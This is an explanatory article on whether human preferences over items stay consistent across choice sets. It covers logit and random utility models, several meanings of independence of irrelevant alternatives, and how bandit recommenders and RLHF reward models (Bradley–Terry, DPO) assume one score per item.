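# Consistent and inconsistent preferences over items in human choice and recommendation models

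## Items, choice sets and preference scores

Preferences over items are consistent across choice sets when the ranking of the items stays the same whatever else is available. Someone with consistent preferences who prefers tea to coffee when those are the only options still prefers tea to coffee when the menu also lists cocoa, juice or a second kind of tea. Economists and psychologists have long studied this property. It now also matters in practice in machine learning, because recommendation programs and chatbot training both rely on records of what people chose. Most of these methods give each item a single number, and such scores can represent only one ranking.

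An item is one thing that somebody can offer or recommend, such as a film, an advertisement or a written answer. The items offered together on one occasion form the choice set, which some authors call a menu or a slate. Choice sets change constantly in practice. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix page with one row of top films, another of films similar to something the user watched recently, and a third of new arrivals. Each row is a choice set, and the same film can appear in several rows alongside different films.

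The program behind such a page has only a record of what it showed and what the person picked, with no access to the person's reasons or to how close the decision was. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models from human choices, likewise represents each observation as a set and one member of that set. If someone picks one film out of five, the record shows that they chose that film over the other four, but not how they would rank those four.

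### Choice probability

Different people can choose different items from the same set, and one person's choice can vary from day to day. A program can therefore at best learn the choice probability P(a|S), which is the chance that a person picks item a from the choice set S.

The simplest way to estimate it is to count. Suppose a streaming service shows its visitors small rows of films and every visitor picks exactly one film. The numbers here are invented.

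| Choice set | Visitors | Picked the thriller | Picked the comedy | Picked the documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thriller, comedy | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | – |
| thriller, documentary | 500 | 400 | – | 100 |
| thriller, comedy, documentary | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

Dividing a film's picks by the number of visitors gives an estimate of its choice probability. The thriller's is about 0.60 against the comedy alone, 0.80 against the documentary alone, and 0.50 when all three are on offer. A lower figure is normal with three films, because visitors split their picks among more options. With 1,000 visitors, an estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

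However, a catalog of 100 films allows more than 75 million different rows of five, and no service will show each row often enough to count what people choose from it. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that research data have the same limitation and typically don't include every choice set, or even every pair.

### The recommender's problem

The service in the table had already decided what to show, but a working recommender has to decide while it is still learning. Researchers model this as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Each item corresponds to a machine, so the bandit literature calls an item an arm.

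Here, the recommender has n items and shows k of them in each round. *Combinatorial Bandits without Total Order for Arms* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) treats k as the number of display slots on the page, all of which the recommender should fill. The user clicks or does not click, and the recommender updates its estimates before the next round. With six items and three slots, there are 20 possible sets.

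Each item on display earns a reward, usually 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The set-dependent reward Q_S(a) is the expected reward of item a when the recommender shows it as part of the set S. If users click a comedy 20 percent of the time when it appears in one row and 35 percent of the time when it appears in another, its expected reward is 0.20 in the first set and 0.35 in the second. The value of a set is the sum of its items' rewards, and the recommender tries to find the set with the highest value. Its regret is the reward it loses by showing other sets before it finds the best one.

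*UCB Provably Learns From Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the setting with a slate of advertisements from which a user clicks one or none. Q_S(a) then equals P(a|S), as long as the set of possible choices includes "none". If users can click several items, the click rates in one set may add up to more than 1, so only the reward notation, Q_S(a), still fits.

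How fast the recommender can learn depends on the feedback. *Semi-bandit feedback* gives the reward of each displayed item, while *full-bandit feedback* gives only the total for the set, such as "two clicks on this page". *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which the recommender gets the total and the identity of one winning item. In that paper's setting, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is larger by a factor of roughly k with totals alone than with item-by-item rewards. *Thompson Sampling for the MNL-Bandit* (2017) models users who take at most one item, so the only feedback in each round is which item, if any, the user took.

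In *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran a field trial of a small recommender for 25 days in a university quiz app with 713 registered participants. For each daily session, the recommender chose each participant's full set of questions before the participant answered any of them. The reward was a correct answer instead of a click, and no participant saw the same question twice. The recommender estimated a success rate for each group of similar questions without accounting for the other questions in the set, so it in effect treated Q_S(a) as independent of S.

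### Scores and the logit formula

For sets that nobody has shown often enough to count, a program needs a rule that carries what people did in one set over to another. The usual rule starts from a preference score, a number v_a for each item a that is higher the more people like the item. The logit model turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(a|S) = exp(v_a) / (sum of exp(v_b) over every item b in S)

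The exponential function exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the thriller has a score of 2, the comedy 1 and the documentary 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. The model predicts that 67 percent of visitors pick the thriller, 24 percent the comedy and 9 percent the documentary. Without the documentary, the sum falls to 10.11, and the model predicts 73 percent for the thriller and 27 percent for the comedy.

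Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0, because the common factor exp(100) cancels from the numerator and denominator. An item that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

The model can also cover visitors who pick nothing by giving "none" its own score, v_0, and adding exp(v_0) to the sum. With v_0 = 1, the three films' shares drop to 53, 20 and 7 percent, and the remaining 20 percent of visitors leave without a film. Yang and colleagues use this form in their logit formula for Q_S(a).

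The formula is called multinomial logit, softmax, Plackett–Luce or the Luce choice rule, among other names. In *Logit*, Train (2012) traces it to R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is in the set. A year later, Jacob Marschak showed that such choices are compatible with people maximizing utility, the economist's word for how much a person values something.

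### Random utility

In a random utility model, a person who always takes the best item can still seem unpredictable, because the randomness comes from what the observer cannot see. Each item a has a utility U_a = v_a + e_a, where v_a is the score and e_a is a random term, and the person takes the item with the highest utility. In an example from Xu and colleagues, each dinner recipe has a general desirability, and each person adds a private bonus to it. Looking back in Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden described how variation in tastes across a population produces choice probabilities that depend on the options' attributes.

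The distribution of the random term determines the formula for the choice probabilities. If the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit model. Train recounts that McFadden proved the converse in 1974, showing that logit probabilities imply random terms of this kind. With two items, a person chooses item a over item b when e_b − e_a is smaller than v_a − v_b. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the S-shaped logistic curve, so the probability of choosing a is 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_a − v_b))). For scores of 2 and 1 this gives 0.73, the probability given above for choosing the thriller over the comedy.

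Gumbel noise is used largely for convenience. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter for transport modelers, explains that the Gumbel distribution is close to the normal distribution and yields a closed-form formula, whereas normal noise leads to the probit model, which is harder to work with. Assuming independence is more demanding, because a visitor in the mood for one thriller is probably in the mood for another, in which case the two random terms are positively correlated.

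### The same formula in reward models

Developers of language models also use the logit formula, mostly with choice sets of two. Nobody can write down a formula for how good a model's response to a prompt is, so developers fit one to human choices in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning.

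In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that takes a post and a summary and outputs a score for how likely people are to prefer the summary. They then trained the summarizing model to write summaries that score highly.

In the terms of the earlier sections, the responses are the items and the pair on the screen is the choice set. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names the scattering of short wavelengths, the other says vaguely that it is physics, and the annotator picks the first. The record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The reward model is most often itself a language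 model, with an added final layer that outputs a single number r. Its predictions follow the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))

This is the logit formula for a set of two items, with r in place of v. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards to human comparisons between short clips of behavior. It likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

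Fitting the model means adjusting the network so that its scores make the recorded choices likely. For each record, the training program computes the probability above and assigns a penalty equal to minus its logarithm. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. The program changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

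Another recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still lists the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. The same mathematics works for more than two responses. If annotators choose from four, the denominator has four terms instead of two, and Xu and colleagues write the penalty in this general form. More often, developers break a ranking of several responses into pairs and train on those, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

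A reward model must score texts that no annotator has ever compared with anything, because the supply of possible responses is practically unlimited. A film recommender mostly avoids this difficulty, since its catalog is finite and a popular film collects thousands of choices. Training can also amplify errors in the reward model's scores. The last stage rewards the language model for high scores and penalizes it for drifting far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, a small gap between two scores can move a large share of the model's output from one response to the other.

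In both uses, an item's score does not depend on the other items in the set. If exp(v_a) is larger than exp(v_b), the formula ranks item a above item b in every set that contains both. People's rankings can change from one set to another. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course describes the preferences that annotators express as dependent on context and framing, and Yang and colleagues built their bandit analysis around cases in which users favor item a in one set and item b in another.

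## What it means for preferences to be consistent across choice sets

To say that users favor item a in one set and item b in another, one needs a rule for comparing items using only how often people click them. Yang and colleagues (2023) define "strong consistent preferences" to formalize the idea that one ranking holds in every set.

The definition applies to the set-dependent rewards Q_S(a) in sets of one fixed size k. It requires a single ordering of all the items that passes the following test. Take any two items a and b, with a above b in the ordering, and any k − 1 other items as companions. Let S be the companions plus a, and let S′ be the same companions plus b. Then:

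1. Q_S(a) ≥ Q_S′(b). The better item earns at least as much as the worse one would earn in its place.
2. Q_S(c) ≤ Q_S′(c) for every companion c. No companion gains when the better item replaces the worse one.
3. The rewards in S add up to at least as much as the rewards in S′.

The first clause covers most of the informal idea. Under the second, items compete with each other, so no item can be attractive enough to draw attention to its neighbors. The third means that replacing an item with a better one never lowers the value of the page, so the k highest-ranked items always form a best set. A recommender choosing three of six items would then need only the ranking of the six items and would not have to compare the 20 possible sets.

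The definition compares two items that take turns in the same slot, whereas the informal idea is more often about two items side by side. These comparisons can disagree. Here are some invented click rates for pages with two items:

| Items shown | Click rates |
|---|---|
| A and B | A 0.30, B 0.40 |
| A and C | A 0.50, C 0.10 |
| B and C | B 0.45, C 0.15 |

The ordering A, B, C satisfies all three clauses. For example, A's click rate is 0.50 when shown with C, while B's is 0.45. Yet users click B more often than A when both are on the page. In the models that follow, comparing two items when each is shown with the same third item gives the same ordering as comparing them directly. In the next example, neither comparison gives a consistent ordering.

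### The camera example

Yang and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with an invented shop that recommends three products at a time to a customer looking for a camera, who accepts at most one. The six candidates are Nikon, Canon, Sony, a generic "Digital Camera", a keyboard and a pair of shoes. In every set, the reward is 0.35 for Nikon, 0.30 for Canon, 0.25 for Sony, and 0.01 each for the keyboard and shoes. Only the generic camera's reward depends on the set, and it equals 0.85 minus the rewards of the other two products in the set. In this example, the customer wants one of the three brands, and the generic camera gets part of the demand for any brand that is missing.

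| Companions | Generic camera earns | Nikon would earn in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes and Keyboard | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Sony and Keyboard | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Canon and Keyboard | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Canon and Sony | 0.30 | 0.35 |

No ordering fits both the first and last rows. If Nikon ranked above the generic camera, the first clause would require 0.35 to be at least 0.83 beside Shoes and Keyboard. If the generic camera ranked above Nikon, the same clause would require 0.30 to be at least 0.35 beside Canon and Sony. The order also reverses when the two cameras are on the same page. With Shoes as the third item, the generic camera gets 0.49 and Nikon gets 0.35, but with Canon as the third item, the generic camera gets 0.20.

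The reversal matters for what the shop should recommend. Every set with the generic camera in it has a value of 0.85, while the three brands together are worth 0.90. Averaged over the ten sets that contain it, the generic camera earns about 0.48, well above Nikon. A program that ranked products by their average reward over all sets would put first the one camera that does not belong in the best set. (The example does satisfy weak optimal set consistency, a milder condition under which a simple algorithm can still find that set.)

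### Rewards can depend on the set without being inconsistent

An item's click rate can change from set to set while the ranking stays the same. In the earlier logit example with three films, adding the documentary to the row lowers the click rates of both the thriller and the comedy, but the thriller's rate remains higher than the comedy's.

The logit model passes the whole test. Let C be the sum of exp(v) over the companions and the option of picking nothing. The reward for an item with score v is exp(v) / (C + exp(v)), which rises with v, so the first clause holds. The reward for a companion c is exp(v_c) / (C + exp(v)), which falls as v rises, so the second clause holds. The chance that the visitor picks nothing also falls as v rises, so the total reward rises and the third clause holds.

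The simplest bandit models go further and give each item a fixed reward across all sets. They pass trivially, with equality in the second clause. Click rates that varied from page to page would therefore be evidence against fixed rewards, but it would take a reversal to conclude that users had no consistent ranking.

### Simple scalability and order independence

Psychologists had worked out conditions of this kind half a century earlier. Amos Tversky, whose papers shaped much of the field, asked what all models with one score per item have in common. The answer in Tversky (1972), in *Choice by elimination*, is a property called simple scalability. Choices have this property if there are scores v and, for each set size, a function F such that

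P(a|S) = F(v_a; scores of the other items in S),

where F rises with the item's own score and falls with the score of any other item. The logit formula is one such function. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of experiments on choice, call theories of this type fixed utility theories, because the utilities stay put and all the randomness is in the decision.

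Simple scalability is more general than the logit model, since it restricts only the direction in which F changes with each score. It still implies a consistent ranking in both senses. Raising an item's score raises its own choice probability and lowers that of every other option, including "none", which gives the three clauses above. And if v_a is larger than v_b, a is more likely to be chosen than b from any set that contains both.

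Scores are invisible, so a researcher who wants to test simple scalability needs a version stated in terms of choices. Order independence is that version. It links what happens when a and b appear together to what each of them does to a third item c:

P(a|S) ≥ P(b|S) exactly when P(c|T with a added) ≤ P(c|T with b added).

Here S is any set that contains both a and b, and T is any set that contains c but neither a nor b. In words, if a is more popular than b, then c must be chosen less often beside a than beside b. Tversky showed that order independence and simple scalability are equivalent, apart from special cases with probabilities of 0 or 1. The invented click rates for A, B and C fail the condition because B is more popular than A when they appear together, but C has a higher click rate beside B (0.15) than beside A (0.10).

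Economists sometimes use the term "simple scalability" in a weaker sense. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) use it to mean only that items with higher utility have higher choice probabilities within a set.

### Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the strictest of the classical conditions, requires the ratio P(a|S) / P(b|S) to be the same in every set S that contains both items. If visitors pick the thriller three times as often as the comedy when only those two are offered, they must still pick it three times as often as the comedy from a row of ten films that includes both.

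IIA implies a fixed ordering of the items, as long as every item has some chance of being picked. Suppose people pick a more often than b when choosing between the two. The ratio of P(a) to P(b) is then above 1, and under IIA it is the same in every set that contains both, so people pick a more often than b in all of those sets. These pairwise orderings also fit together into one ranking. If people pick a more often than b, and b more often than c, then P(a) > P(b) > P(c) in the set of all three items. By IIA, people then pick a more often than c in every set that contains both.

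The ratios also supply the scores. Choose any item r as a yardstick, and let w_a be the ratio of a's choice probability to r's. The ratio between a and b is then w_a / w_b, and because the probabilities in a set add up to 1,

P(a|S) = w_a / (sum of w_b over every item b in S).

Setting v_a = log w_a gives the logit formula, so IIA and the logit model are equivalent. IIA implies both strong consistent preferences and a fixed order within sets.

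Luce originally stated the assumption as the choice axiom, a rule about choosing in stages. The probability of picking a from a large set must equal the probability of picking something from a subset that contains a, multiplied by the probability of picking a when only that subset is offered. In the logit example, visitors pick the thriller or the comedy 91 percent of the time when all three films are offered, and they pick the thriller 73 percent of the time when the documentary is removed. The product is 67 percent, the thriller's share in the full row.

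In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) studied the choice axiom when some items may have zero probability of being chosen. They showed that a person who satisfies the axiom behaves as if they first use an ordinary ranking to eliminate everything except the items tied for best, then choose among those with probabilities given by the logit formula. For example, a viewer might never pick a documentary when a thriller or comedy is available, but still split evenings between thrillers and comedies in a steady ratio.

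The converse fails because the order of the shares can stay the same while their ratios change. Suppose the thriller's utility averages 1 and the comedy's and documentary's average 0, and each visitor's utilities vary around these averages by independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 1. When only the thriller and comedy are on offer, 76.0 percent of visitors pick the thriller and 24.0 percent pick the comedy, a ratio of 3.17. When all three films are on offer, the shares are 63.4, 18.3 and 18.3 percent, and the ratio of thriller to comedy rises to 3.46. The ranking is the same in both sets, but IIA is false. The departure is quite small, since a logit model fitted to the pair would predict 61.3 percent for the thriller in the set of three.

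### Random utility and regularity

The normal example keeps its order because the random terms are independent and have the same distribution. Manski and Sheshinski credit the general result to a 1975 paper by Manski. It holds because, if v_a is larger than v_b, exchanging the random terms of a and b turns any draw in which b has the highest utility into an equally likely draw in which a does. So a has the highest utility at least as often as b.

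Yang and colleagues prove that random utility models are consistent when their random terms are independent and identically distributed. Their survey of earlier work leaves out this condition and wrongly describes random utility models as a whole as assuming a consistent preference.

A variant of the camera shop example refutes it. Out of 100 customers, 35 want a Nikon, 30 a Canon and 25 a Sony, and 10 don't want to buy anything. Customers who can't get their brand take the generic camera, except for five Nikon customers who leave. This is a random utility model, because every customer has one fixed ranking and always takes the best available option, and the only randomness is in which customer walks in. The generic camera sells to 85 customers when offered with Shoes and Keyboard, while a Nikon in its place would sell to 35. The generic camera sells to only 30 when offered with Canon and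 Sony, while a Nikon in its place would still sell to 35. The shop's sales figures are therefore inconsistent across choice sets even though each customer is consistent. The utilities here are far from independent, because a customer who values one brand highly ranks the other two below buying nothing.

General random utility models do have one restriction, called regularity, which means that adding an item to a set never raises the probability of choosing an item already there. Anyone who chooses an item from the larger set likes it best there, and so also likes it best in any smaller set that contains it. This argument depends on using one joint distribution of utilities for all sets, as Rieskamp and colleagues do in their definition. Manski and Sheshinski let the distribution of errors change with the choice set, and they point out that without further restrictions such a model is compatible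 with any choice probabilities.

Neither regularity nor consistent ordering implies the other. The 100 camera customers satisfy regularity but have no common ordering. For an example of the reverse, suppose people pick A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 65 percent of the time, and B over C 55 percent of the time. When offered all three, they pick A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent, and C 10 percent. The order is A, B, C in every choice set, and the figures satisfy simple scalability. But adding C to the first pair raises A's share from 60 to 70 percent, which violates regularity.

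Some authors define context-independence in a way that matches random utility rather than consistent ordering. In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) call preferences context-independent if ranking a small set of items gives the same distribution of rankings as ranking all the items and then removing those outside the small set. They note that this condition is weaker than Luce's axiom. The camera customers meet the condition exactly, because each would use the same ranking either way. A dataset can therefore be context-independent in this sense and still have no single ranking of items for a recommender to learn.

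### Several conditions called IIA

The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" refers to at least four conditions, and a result about one often does not hold for another.

| Condition | What it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's ratio rule | Choice probabilities in sets of any size | The ratio between two items is the same in every set with both |
| Contraction rule | A person who always takes the same item from a given set | Whoever takes an item from a large set also takes it from any smaller set that contains it |
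| Arrow's condition | Voting rules | The group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how each voter ranks those two |
| Binary independence | Choice probabilities in pairs | If a does better than b against one opponent, it does better against any other |

The contraction rule is the version for choices without randomness. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state that a person satisfies it exactly when some preference ranking explains all of that person's choices. They illustrate a violation with someone who chooses hotels in two steps, first eliminating any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then applying a more complicated rule to the rest. This person may choose hotel c when the only other option is a, but choose a when b is also available, because b eliminates c.

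The contraction rule allows no chance variation, so it doesn't constrain the ratios of choice probabilities. Luce nevertheless considered his own axiom its natural counterpart for probabilities, and wrote in 1977 that it served as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Paramesh Ray, who compared the various conditions in 1973, objected that Luce's version "falls in a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who quote both, mostly agree with Luce. They prove that if a person obeys Luce's axiom, the items that person ever picks from each set satisfy the contraction rule's extension to ties. The axiom also restricts how often the person picks each item.

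Arrow's condition for voting restricts the method of counting ballots rather than the preferences of individual voters. It holds the candidates fixed and varies the ballots. A voting rule can violate it even when every voter's preferences are perfectly consistent.

Binary independence is the least familiar of the four, although psychologists have tested it often. Rieskamp and colleagues treat it as equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, following a 1969 result by Tversky and Edward Russo. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains why a single scale of scores leads to this condition. If b lies between a and c on the scale, the distance from a to c must be at least as large as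 the distance from a to b or from b to c.

In the same review, Rieskamp and colleagues write that there is no logical connection between IIA and regularity. This is correct if IIA means binary independence, which does not restrict choice probabilities in sets of three or more items. If IIA means Luce's ratio rule, it does imply regularity, because the ratio rule implies the logit formula, where each added item increases the denominator and so lowers the probability of choosing any existing item.

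### Random error, cycles and change over time

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. In the experiments that Rieskamp and colleagues review, participants who saw the same pair of gambles twice typically switched in about 25 percent of cases. The economist John Hey had 53 people make the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions. On average they changed 11 percent of their choices between the first two sessions and 9 percent between the last two, and only one person made identical choices in the last three sessions. Some of these switches may reflect indifference, since Hey's participants had no option to say that they liked two gambles equally.

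None of this counts as inconsistency across choice sets, because the set was the same each time and choice probabilities already allow for it. Estimates of them also contain sampling error, which can look like a failure of IIA. In the invented visitor counts at the start of the previous section, the ratio of thriller to comedy is 1.50 in the pair and 1.43 in the row of three, and the ratio of thriller to documentary falls from 4.0 to 3.3. With that many visitors, chance alone would often produce differences this large. A reversal between two sets must be larger than chance would often produce to show inconsistency.

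Cycles are a more serious inconsistency. In a cycle, people choose A over B most of the time, B over C, and C over A. Tversky wrote in 1969 that random inconsistency alone cannot produce such violations, because they break even weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority choices in pairs be consistent with some ranking. Experimenters have looked for cycles with mixed success. A cycle rules out a single ranking across choice sets, because any order (or tie) that emerges when people choose from all three items must disagree with at least one of the pairs.

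Preferences can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) treats inconsistent choices between a set and its subsets as a violation separate from failures of transitivity. Even choices from pairs can have a clear order and still fail the definition of strong consistent preferences. Rieskamp and colleagues report an experiment by Barbara Mellers and others with three gambles. Gamble A offered a 29 percent chance of $3, B a 5 percent chance of $17.50, and C a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People chose A over B 59 percent of the time, B over C 72 percent of the time, and A over C 51 percent of the time. The majority choices rank the gambles A, B, C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it would require people to choose A over C at least 72 percent of the time.

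The swap test instead gives a contradictory, circular order for the same gambles. Against C, people chose B 72 percent of the time and A only 51, so B must rank above A. Against A, they chose C 49 percent of the time and B only 41, so C must rank above B. Against B, they chose A 59 percent of the time and C only 28, so A must rank above C. Mellers and a coauthor suggested that B and C have such similar chances of winning that people mainly notice the difference in prizes, which makes B look much better than C. A's chances of winning are quite different from C's, so A would get no such advantage.

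Finally, preferences can change with time or experience. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* by having crowdworkers read 50 newspaper-style comics and rate each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, one each for family, office, gag, conservative political and liberal political humor. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw the same comics one series at a time, ten from each. If each series had a fixed expected reward, as standard bandit algorithms assume, its average rating should have been about the same in both groups.

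The rotating group rated three of the five series higher: the liberal political comics by 0.57 points, the conservative ones by 0.45 and the family comics by 0.29. The differences for the gag and office comics, 0.13 and 0.05 points, were too small to distinguish from chance. Daily comics readers rated every series higher when its comics came in one block, by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while lighter readers rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.47 points.

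Each reading-habit group had only 16 to 23 people, and the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling individual ratings as if one person's ratings were unrelated to each other, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The main comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two orders and used the same comics in both. It shows that what people have just read affects how much they enjoy the next comic.

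This does not show inconsistency across choice sets, because readers saw one comic at a time, with nothing on the page to compare it with. On a real recommendation page, the effect of the other items is easy to confuse with a change in preferences over time. If a streaming service shows a comedy and a thriller in one row of films in January and in a different row in June, and the comedy overtakes the thriller, the cause could be the other films in the row or a change in what viewers want. To separate these causes, the service has to show both rows during the same period and assign visitors to them at random.

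## Why reward models and recommenders assume consistency

The designers of recommendation algorithms and reward models choose their formulas largely for convenience, and those formulas imply that preferences are consistent. The designers seldom claim that people's preferences are consistent in fact.

### Where the assumption enters

Yang and colleagues compare nine algorithms, including their own, for learning from sets of items. Seven of them assume consistent preferences. In the names below, UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", an optimistic estimate of an item's reward, and MNL for "multinomial logit".

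| Algorithms | What they assume about rewards | Can two items swap places between sets? |
|---|---|---|
| CUCB, CombUCB1, ESCB | Each item has one expected reward in all sets | No |
| MNL-TS, Exploration-Exploitation for MNL, MaxMin-UCB, Rec-MaxMin-UCB | Each item has one logit score | No |
| Choice Bandits | One item has the highest reward in any set | Yes, except for the best item |
| The algorithm of Yang and colleagues | Weak optimal set consistency | Yes |

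Algorithms that assume each item has a fixed reward combine all of that item's clicks into one average, regardless of what else was on the page. If an item's click rate changes with the other items shown, that average depends on which sets of items the algorithm showed.

Logit algorithms let click rates vary, but only as the formula allows. *Finally Rank-Breaking Conquers MNL Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2025) describes an earlier method that shows the same set repeatedly until a user picks nothing, and counts how often users picked each item before that. Under the logit formula, the average count for item a is exp(v_a) / exp(v_0) whatever else is in the set, so the algorithm can combine counts from different sets. In the invented camera shop, the generic camera sells 5.5 times for every customer who leaves with nothing when it is shown beside Shoes and Keyboard (0.83 against 0.15), but only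 2.0 times when it is shown beside Canon and Sony. The algorithm would wrongly treat both figures as noisy measurements of the same quantity.

Saha and Gaillard avoid the repetition by splitting each choice into pairs, a technique called rank-breaking. When a user picks the comedy from a row of three films, their algorithm records a win for the comedy over each of the other two films and over "none". It then adds up the wins from all rows. This works because, under IIA, the odds between the comedy and the thriller are the same in every row.

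Many recommenders calculate an item's score from features of the item and the user. In *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification*, Yang, Sen and Sanghavi (2023) note that the usual framework for choosing sets of items this way "implicitly assumes an underlying consistent reward model". The social network X released the code behind its main feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The feed's ranking model scores many candidate posts in one batch, but the engineers blocked the connections through which one post could affect another's score. Mintlify's documentation page for the code, *Candidate isolation*, gives practical reasons for this. Without the block, a post's score would change from batch to batch, and the system could not store scores for reuse.

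A Bradley–Terry reward model likewise scores a response without any information about what it will compete with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices, but it makes the same assumption. Xu and colleagues show why. Suppose a developer trains a language model to earn a high reward r, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point. In the best solution, the probability of each response x is proportional to P_start(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where P_start(x) is its probability under the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

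r(x) = β log(P_new(x) / P_start(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the logit formula. DPO replaces the score with the remaining term and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the recorded choices. If training raises one response's probability from 1 to 2 percent and lowers another's from 1 to 0.5 percent, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. With β = 1, the formula then predicts that people choose the first response over the second 80 percent of the time. Each response has only one number, so DPO cannot represent a reversal either.

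### Predicting choices that nobody has recorded

The main argument for one score per item is that programs must predict choices from sets they have never shown. The invented streaming service in the first section never offered the comedy and the documentary without the thriller. A logit model fitted to the choices of its 3,500 visitors gives exp(v) values of 1 for the thriller, 0.68 for the comedy and 0.28 for the documentary, so it predicts that 71 percent of visitors would pick the comedy if offered only the comedy and the documentary. The model also matches the recorded choices fairly well. For example, it predicts 594 picks for the thriller when only the thriller and the comedy are offered, and the service counted 600.

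Reward models have to fill much larger gaps in their comparison data. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast this data with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to infer scores from features of the text.

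A small recommender may not need to predict choices. The camera shop has only 20 possible sets of three products, so it could show each one to 1,000 customers and count their choices. This soon becomes impossible as the catalog grows. One of Yang and colleagues' simulations has 20 items and shows 10 at a time, which gives 184,756 sets. Showing each to 1,000 visitors would take about 185 million visitors and produce a table of 1.8 million click rates. The logit model describes the same sets with 20 scores, plus one for "none". A good algorithm would stop showing a poor set long before 1,000 visitors had seen it, but it would still have to try every set unless the results from one set helped predict the results from others.

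### How much the sets must have in common

If click rates can vary arbitrarily between sets, results from one set can't be used to predict results for another. A recommender could try 184,755 sets, and the last one could still be the best, with no evidence of this in the earlier clicks. Yang and colleagues call this "an impossible situation for an online learner". A recommender with a large catalog therefore has to assume that click rates in different sets are related in some way.

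A single ordering of the items is only one possible link. The camera shop has no consistent ordering, yet six numbers determine all 60 rewards in its 20 sets: the fixed rewards of the five other products, and the total of 0.85 for any set with the generic camera. A logit model without a "none" option would also use six numbers. If the shop knew the rule, it could learn all six from two sets, one with the three brands and the other with the generic camera, Shoes and Keyboard. It could then work out the rewards in the other 18 sets and find that the three brands together are the best choice.

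A real shop wouldn't know this rule in advance, and if it gives each item one score, it doesn't need to know which products can replace each other. But a weaker assumption can also be enough for learning, such as weak optimal set consistency or the single best item that Choice Bandits assumes. The need to generalize therefore justifies assuming some structure, but not necessarily one ranking.

### The convenience of scores

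With a score for each item, a program can find the best 10 of 20 items by sorting them instead of searching through all 184,756 possible sets. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm sorts optimistic estimates of the scores in each round. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of items and the number of rounds, and does not depend on the number of possible sets.

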